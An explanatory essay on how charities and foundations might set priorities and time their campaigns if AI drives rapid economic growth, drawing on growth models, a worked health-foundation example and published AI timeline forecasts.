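# Setting priorities and timing advocacy when AI might cause rapid economic growth

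## The transition in question and the decisions it affects

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. AI has not yet had an effect that large, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether and when it will. The disagreement matters to charities, foundations and policy movements because much of what they pay for takes a long time to work. A vaccine programme, for example, may need ten years before the first child gets a dose. If the economy and technology have changed radically by then, the programme might be worth far less than its founders expected, or in some cases far more.

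### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" for its own planning. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) loosely defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition requires any one of three conditions. The first is that AI can do, without human help, everything that scientists do in developing some technology that then transforms the economy. The second is that AI can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 (or that earned more than half of the world's wages), unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people. The third is that a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself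 drives the transition.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The loose one is about what happens to the world, while much of the detailed one is about what AI systems could do if people used them. A malaria charity has to care mainly about what happens, because AI capabilities don't reduce cases until something changes in clinics and households. "The transition" means the period in which transformative AI, if it comes, changes the economy and technology much faster than before.

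People tend to underestimate how big a change "transformative AI" implies. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers took it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is usually something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any other, including those around the Black Death and the two world wars. A technology that made every office a fifth more productive would be a very big deal but still fall well short of transformative.

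Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different idea, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by cognitive ability rather than economic work, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

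A system could score 100% on that scale while the economy carried on much as before, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. The transition could also happen without a system that scores 100%. In one of Karnofsky's examples, AI systems speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but still lack many ordinary human abilities. So a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not enough to predict when the transition will happen.

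A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to different dates for the arrival of a given level of AI. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put at least a 10% probability on transformative AI within twenty years. Two people with the same median year can still have good reason to plan differently if one sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years and the other sees almost none.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rough bands of decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. It also cites a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year,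 so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's test would mean growth several times faster than any in the modern record of the world economy. A report for Open Philanthropy uses a third measure, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them.

Takeoff speed roughly determines how much warning a charity gets. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* considers whether human-level AI might arrive without warning or many years after AI that is nearly as capable. A foundation with years of warning can wait for signs and then change its grants, but if the warning is short, it must have its plans ready beforehand.

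### What different growth rates mean

Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year over the same period, according to the full report published by Open Philanthropy.

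The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate. At 2% that is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years. (The popular shortcut, 70 divided by the percentage, works well at 2% and 7% but gives too short a time at 30%.)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
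| 7% | 10 years | 2 times | 5.4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

Some poorer countries have grown at 7% a year for decades, largely by adopting technology that others had already invented. The world economy has never grown at 30% a year. A 700-fold increase in 25 years is so far outside experience that it is hard to take literally, and growth might well run into some limit long before then.

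Davidson gives two examples of what a tenfold speedup would mean. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk. By 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years at the faster pace. Both examples cover the spread of a technology as well as its invention, which is demanding because firms and households would also have to change their habits ten times faster. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace as long as total output grew by 30%.

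Davidson adds that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, since that depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet. Explosive growth is also not quite the same as the transition, although a draft report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. AI-based surveillance, for example, could transform politics with little effect on output. And people might make the decisions that determine how the transition goes years before growth picks up, in which case anyone who waited for the output statistics would act too late.

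### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems to find where extra money or work does the most good. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* uses "cause" to mean the field around a particular problem, such as preventing pandemics or reducing animal suffering, in which a funder needs expertise and contacts before it can give well. Open Philanthropy considered the choice of causes a philanthropist's most important decision, because additional money may accomplish much more in some fields than in others.

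It judged causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how little money and attention others give it) and their tractability (whether more money would bring clear progress). Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* uses the same criteria and illustrates them with health problems. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Lead poisoning causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, but philanthropists gave only $10–15 million a year to address it before 2024. It also looks tractable, since blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by about 30% after the authorities acted against lead in turmeric.

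The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turns the criteria into a product of three terms (it says "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability):

good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

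The formula is written this way so that the middle quantities cancel. Suppose a disease causes the loss of a million years of healthy life, people spend $100 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve a tenth of the problem. An extra $1 million would then raise spending by 1%, solve about 0.1% of the problem and gain 1,000 healthy years, at $1,000 each. If people already spent $10 billion a year on the disease and nothing else differed, the same $1 million would gain only ten healthy years, at $100,000 each.

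That last step relies on neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight with too little justification. 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. It also warns that defining a problem narrowly can make it look more pressing, so that malaria will rank above "global health".

The product measures cost-effectiveness at the margin, meaning what the next dollar buys given what others already spend. This can be very different from the average. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and several large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor may be able to add little. People fund the best opportunities first, so returns fall as money comes in. A funder's funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant.

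The values of the three terms also change over time, and it is easy to use today's values without noticing. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future than they do now. That would be a small flaw if conditions changed slowly. But if AI systems were to do most medical research ten years from now, a disease that looks neglected today could by then receive far more research and be much easier to cure. The transition could also create problems that hardly anyone works on yet.

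### A health foundation under three futures

Imagine a health foundation with an endowment of $600 million, no new donors, and investments that earn 5% a year after inflation. It must decide which problems to work on, how fast to spend and when to campaign. Growth might jump in 5 years, in 25 years or never. Suppose, to begin with, that after a jump new medicines and new wealth defeat the diseases that the foundation fights, with or without its help. (All the figures are made up, and kept simple.)

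Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million on either mosquito nets that prevent 20,000 deaths over the next three years, or research that produces a vaccine in twelve years, which then prevents 4,000 deaths a year for thirty years. If growth never jumps, the research prevents 120,000 deaths, six times as many as the nets. If growth jumps in 25 years, the vaccine has only thirteen years in which to make a difference, but it still prevents 52,000. If growth jumps in five years, the new medicine that follows would save everyone the vaccine would have saved, so the foundation should buy nets. A foundation unsure whether the jump will come in 5 or 25 years would have to give the early date a probability above about 60% before nets became the better choice, so with these numbers, taking the early date seriously is not enough to reverse the decision.

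The pace of spending also changes. A foundation that expects no jump can pay out $30 million a year forever. To use up the endowment, it would pay out about $43 million a year over 25 years, or about $139 million a year over five. At the five-year pace, it might not find enough good nets programmes to fund, and its last grants would then fall below any sensible funding bar. A jump might also multiply the value of its investments, which would be a reason to hold money back if there were still sick people to help afterwards.

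A campaign's lead time is the time from its start to its first effect. Suppose a law against lead in paint and spices takes six years to win and enforce. If growth never jumps, the foundation can wait until the politics look favourable, though each year of delay exposes another year's children to lead. If growth jumps in 25 years, a campaign that starts now gives 19 years of protection before the jump, and each year of waiting removes one of them. If growth jumps in five years, the law takes effect a year after the jump. The foundation might then prefer to campaign on something that the transition could settle, such as the terms on which poor countries get medicines that AI helped to discover. That choice depends on the possibility of lock-in, meaning a decision or state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. If later governments could easily rewrite the terms, the campaign would be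 less urgent.

Much of this depends on the assumption that a jump in growth would end the diseases. If rich countries boom and poor ones see little of the growth, malaria will outlast the jump, and the vaccine will keep much of its value even in the five-year case. So the foundation needs a view about who would benefit from the transition and when it would happen.

### How altruists came to divide over AI

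The question has split effective altruism in particular, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where their money and careers will do the most good. Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016, when AI could still be treated as one cause among many. Rapid progress made that harder, and in March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it was shifting its strategy towards AGI. Some people now treat AI as displacing every other cause. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reports meeting people in AI safety who regard the wider movement as a legacy that will fade away, and who don't mind. Others plan as if AI will change little. Tobias Häberli, in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, sees this in much work on other causes. One reply to his post pointed out in defence of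 such work that investors in capital markets are not betting on an imminent transformation, and another asked whether malaria and factory farming, which cause suffering now, should have to wait. A third group keeps the older causes but revises its work on each by asking what a programme would still be worth in a world changed by AI. Both MacAskill and Häberli want more people to do this. People's attitudes do not depend only on how soon they expect transformative AI. Häberli notes that many who expect AI to be transformative work on something else anyway, because they see no opening for themselves in AI or doubt that they would be good at it.

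## Judging whether AI could make growth jump

Economists use their models of ordinary growth to study whether AI could make growth jump. In many of these models, growth jumps once machines can do all the work that people do. Economists disagree mainly about what happens when machines can do most of that work but not all.

### Labour that an economy can build

A common way to describe an economy is the production function

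Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital and changes nothing else, output rises by only 23%, because the same workers now have to run twice as many machines. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and again adds 23%. A country therefore can't grow rich by buying machines alone, and it can't buy workers at all. Labour is the input that nobody can build.

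Now suppose that AI can do any job. L then includes AI workers as well as people, and firms can buy AI workers with their output, just as they buy machines. Doubling both K and L doubles output, which pays for the next doubling. Growth can continue even if technology doesn't improve. Its speed depends on how much the economy invests and what an AI worker costs.

In the model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the economy grows by more than 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Their best guess is that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which 2023 chips could match for about $15,000. At that price, an economy would have to save 20% of its output to grow that fast, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country.

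This result is sensitive to the assumed cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, near the high end of estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Chip prices have been halving about every 2.5 years, so about eight years of progress would offset the higher computing cost. The calculation also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put an industrial welding robot at roughly $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to save more than 80% of its output. Many AI workers would need no robot, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, but the example shows why Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse their figure.

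AI workers could also do research, and this makes the argument for a jump considerably stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where K now includes everything that an economy can build, AI workers among them. Technology improves according to

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is the investment in research. The parameter φ describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ describes how much extra research effort helps. Growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from a well-known study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If β is 1, a doubling of all inputs doubles output directly and in the long run also improves technology by about 25%, so that output ends up 2.5 times as large. Each round then pays for a bigger one. Growth would accelerate even if ideas became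 harder to find at the present rate, as long as β stayed above 0.68.

History offers some support for the idea that AI could make growth jump. Growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and for most of that time more output led to more labour. More food fed more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. This loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth stopped speeding up. AI workers would restore the loop, because output could again be used to add labour. However, output figures for the distant past are poor, and researchers dispute how well such a model fits them.

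According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gives explosive growth this century a 30% probability if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but they warn against high confidence because they are applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. A planner shouldn't treat the two estimates as independent, because Erdil and Besiroglu build on Davidson's report and Open Philanthropy supported both projects.

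### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate AI's potential effect on technology rather than on economic output. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

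AI still does a small part of the world's research, so this growth hardly affects the total yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen in the ten years after AI matched the combined effort of human researchers. In their conservative case, developers can no longer make training runs larger, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade. They calculate that making a century of technical progress in ten years would require about 600 times as much research effort, even allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. The conservative case would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress at the present rate.

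Besides thinking, research requires building laboratories, running experiments and waiting for the results of clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, still a thousand times less than their conservative case provides. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it. But they assumed the size of their allowance rather than measuring it, and the most serious objection to explosive growth suggests that it might be far too small.

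### Weak links

In a growth model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over more and more tasks, yet growth can stay moderate because essential tasks that are hard to improve limit total output. A hospital with a perfect diagnostic system, for example, still needs nurses and porters. Growth can still explode in the model if AI takes over all production and all research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the essential tasks that are hard to improve weak links, and try to measure how much they matter. They describe work by Davidson, by Erdil and Besiroglu, and by the research organisation Epoch AI, which published a growth model called GATE in 2025, as showing theoretical possibilities.

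That depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task's output with more of another's. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, unlimited output from one task would make total output unlimited. Between zero and one, unlimited output from some tasks raises total output by only a limited amount.

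An elasticity of 0.5 works like a journey in stages. Suppose a trip has two stages of an hour each, and someone makes one of them instantaneous. The trip now takes one hour instead of two, so the traveller goes twice as fast and no faster. In the same way, perfect automation of tasks worth half of output only doubles output. If the instantaneous stages had taken up 90% of the time, the traveller would go ten times as fast. Jones and Tonetti's general formula is

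new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of output paid for the tasks that machines now do perfectly and σ is the elasticity.

Under the formula, the remaining tasks keep the same number of workers and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks. With 90% automation, the last tenth of tasks then has ten times as many workers and machines, so output rises a hundredfold rather than tenfold. The table shows the annual growth under each assumption if the change took ten years.

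| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity | Nobody moves | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times (3% a year) | 2.7 times (10% a year) |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times (7% a year) | 4 times (15% a year) |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times (10% a year) | 27 times (39% a year) |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times (26% a year) | 100 times (58% a year) |

Reality probably lies between the last two columns. A programmer who loses a job can become a nurse or an electrician, but that takes years and requires a licence, so a faster transition would be closer to the column in which nobody moves. The right elasticity between tasks is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which they do partly by giving whole tasks to machines. The elasticity between tasks is therefore probably lower.

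Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with an elasticity of 0.3, perfectly automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%. Perfectly automating everything software does now would raise it by less than 2%.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. Suppose that experiments and equipment account for half the cost of research, that their quantity stays fixed, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Unlimited AI thinking would then only double research effort, but the calculation needs 600 times as much. To reach that, thinking would have to make up more than 99.8% of the cost of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation, and that firms would have strong reasons to build more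 laboratories and eventually robots to staff them. They also point out that technology as a whole could advance by a century even if medicine didn't advance at all, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields moved fast enough. That may be right, but a foundation waiting for a malaria vaccine would still need medicine to advance.

### How long the weak links might last

The table treats automation as a single event. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a gradual process in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. In one version, the machines that private businesses use keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as Jones and Tonetti estimate they have since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without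 the acceleration.

In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (Nobody expects infinite income. It means that the simulated economy has passed the point where the model could describe a real one.)

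Growth speeds up in both versions, and even in the slow one it approaches 19% a year in the very long run. In the slow version, whether machines will eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. A planner watching the growth statistics during such a period could not tell whether an explosion or a slowdown was coming.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers are uncertain, and they warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change. To measure how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one, a method they call "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as estimated, their figure for how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

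A more basic objection is that past automation might be a poor guide to AI. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does. Tractors couldn't learn other jobs, such as teaching, but a system that can learn any job might take over the last tasks soon after the first. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

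The two sides agree that growth would speed up mostly in the late stages of automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth can accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that if machines take over a constant 1% of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end, because the last tasks were holding back all the others. The two sides still disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and no growth model can settle that.

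Some economists expect much smaller effects, at least for now. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu (2024) that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. At these rates, AI would make the economy about 1% or 7% more productive after ten years, and neither gain is close to a transition. But both forecasts cover only one decade and don't address what would happen if AI could later do most work.

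### Rules, resources and demand

Governments could stop a jump by restricting AI. They could limit large training runs, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals, which would create weak links by law. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since the rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades while AI became cheaper to build and more tempting to use. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans. This example is weaker than it seems, because England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners who wanted it, whereas the question here is whether countries might refuse to use one themselves. Local opposition has already stopped some of the building that AI depends on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026)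 note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Distrust of AI could have much the same effect as regulation. If firms can't rely on AI systems to do what they are told, they will keep people in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could plausibly block explosive growth if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity were about a third. With those numbers, output would rise only eightfold even if everyone moved to the remaining tasks, which over forty years is about 5% a year.

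Land and energy must limit growth eventually, but the limits may be a long way off. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before these limits stopped it, even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30% a year that would take about 18 years, so these limits would allow a period of explosive growth before ending it.

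It may be harder to build factories and power stations quickly enough. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as that peak. Erdil and Besiroglu don't find that implausible if AI helps with the building. But China was largely catching up, whereas an economy at the frontier would have to invent its own equipment and methods.

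A lack of demand could also limit growth. When a population doubles, so does the number of buyers, but AI workers don't buy anything, so the existing human population would have to consume far more per head. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply most countries' output many times over without any new technology. People might also insist on human teachers, carers and musicians. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that those who raise this objection are not imagining AI that can really take a person's place, but some people may care who does a job as well as how well it is done. If they spend enough on human services, those services will limit growth however capable AI is.

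### Whether AI progress sustains itself

Many predictions of a sudden jump rely on AI systems speeding up AI research, so that each generation builds a better one more quickly. Cunningham and his co-authors, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when this loop would sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would grow faster and faster without any increase in human researchers or computing power. In their basic model this happens if

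(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If the terms multiply to less than one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

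The best available guess is about 9% per point. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, during a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, and even the reported gain is below the threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

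This is evidence that AI research was not yet accelerating under its own power, but the margin is small. The effect of each point is probably rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% that the engineers' answers imply. However, a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop just as AI systems became good at everything else in research.

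A self-sustaining loop would not necessarily make the economy jump, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, and slow progress in messier work. The economy could also jump without such a loop. If AI eventually learns to do most jobs through ordinary progress, with companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips, the argument about labour that an economy can build still applies. The loop affects how suddenly a jump would come more than how large it would be.

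### How large a jump to plan for

The size of a jump in growth depends more on what AI still can't do than on how well it does everything else. A robot that can rewire an old house, or a drug regulator that accepts simulations in place of some trials, would therefore be stronger evidence of a coming jump than a solved mathematics problem.

Planning only for normal growth and explosive growth would be a mistake, because much of the table lies between the two. Growth of 7–15% a year for a decade would be far outside the experience of rich countries. If a poor country with an income of $1,000 per person shared fully in growth of 7% a year, its income would be about $2,000 per person after ten years, and it would probably still need help with malaria. At 30% a year, its income would be nearly $14,000 per person, and it could pay for its own nets and clinics. A foundation that treated both cases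 as "the transition" could stop helping people who still needed it.

Davidson's 30% and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are reasonable starting points for the probability of explosive growth this century, though Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation is a good reason to go lower. A figure below about 5% would be hard to defend, because it requires near certainty that people will keep doing some essential tasks or that governments will hold AI back for decades. A figure above 90% requires near certainty that none of the obstacles will matter. Planners can't get a better figure by multiplying the obstacles' probabilities as if they were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that several of them depend on the same elasticity, so if one turns out to be serious, others probably will too.

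Even if growth stays slow, AI could still change a lot. Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add little to output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

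## Judging how near the transition is

A foundation that gives explosive growth a 30% chance this century still has to decide whether to plan for 2029 or 2070. Published forecasts can help, but the foundation can't simply average their dates, because forecasters are often predicting different events.

### What the forecasters are dating

Of the well-known forecasters, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, predicts the earliest dates. One of its milestones is an Automated Coder, which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. A third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at nearly all cognitive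 tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a planner has to account for a slowdown separately. For example, if the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, the planner's figure is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. A slowdown is a serious possibility, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly asked the AI industry for one in September 2026.

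The group has changed its dates often. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), it judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, and it moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. A charity that rewrote its ten-year plan after every large change would have done so three times in one year.

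The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts. The experts' median date is 2050. The institute's own June 2026 report explains that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median member considers 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The panel answered in April and May, months before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's mind.

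In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). These forecasts also depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026 showed a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" but October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, be able to assemble a complicated model car.

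None of these events is the transition, so a planner needs to estimate both when very capable AI will arrive and how long its effects will take to follow.

### Task lengths and their ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times human experts on each task and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate it was only 27 minutes, and this figure will matter more to an employer who can't check every piece of work.

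METR originally found that task lengths doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold a year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year. It also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can no longer increase it so quickly.

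METR can't easily check that prediction, because it is running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well each predicts data it was not fitted to, and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

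A model that completes long tasks on a test can't necessarily do a job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that readers were wrong to take METR's trend as proof of AGI within five years. It points out that language models had beaten people at a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. The comparison is weaker now that models do a great deal of paid programming, but good scores on software tasks are still little evidence that models can do nursing or run a ministry.

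### AI research at Anthropic

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, very capable AI could arrive much sooner than the older trends suggest. Until recently, most of the evidence about this speed-up came from asking researchers how much AI helped them. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of one such survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

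The most important recent evidence for a near transition is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

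The estimate is very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that the tests might exaggerate the real improvement because they consist of easily checked work. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

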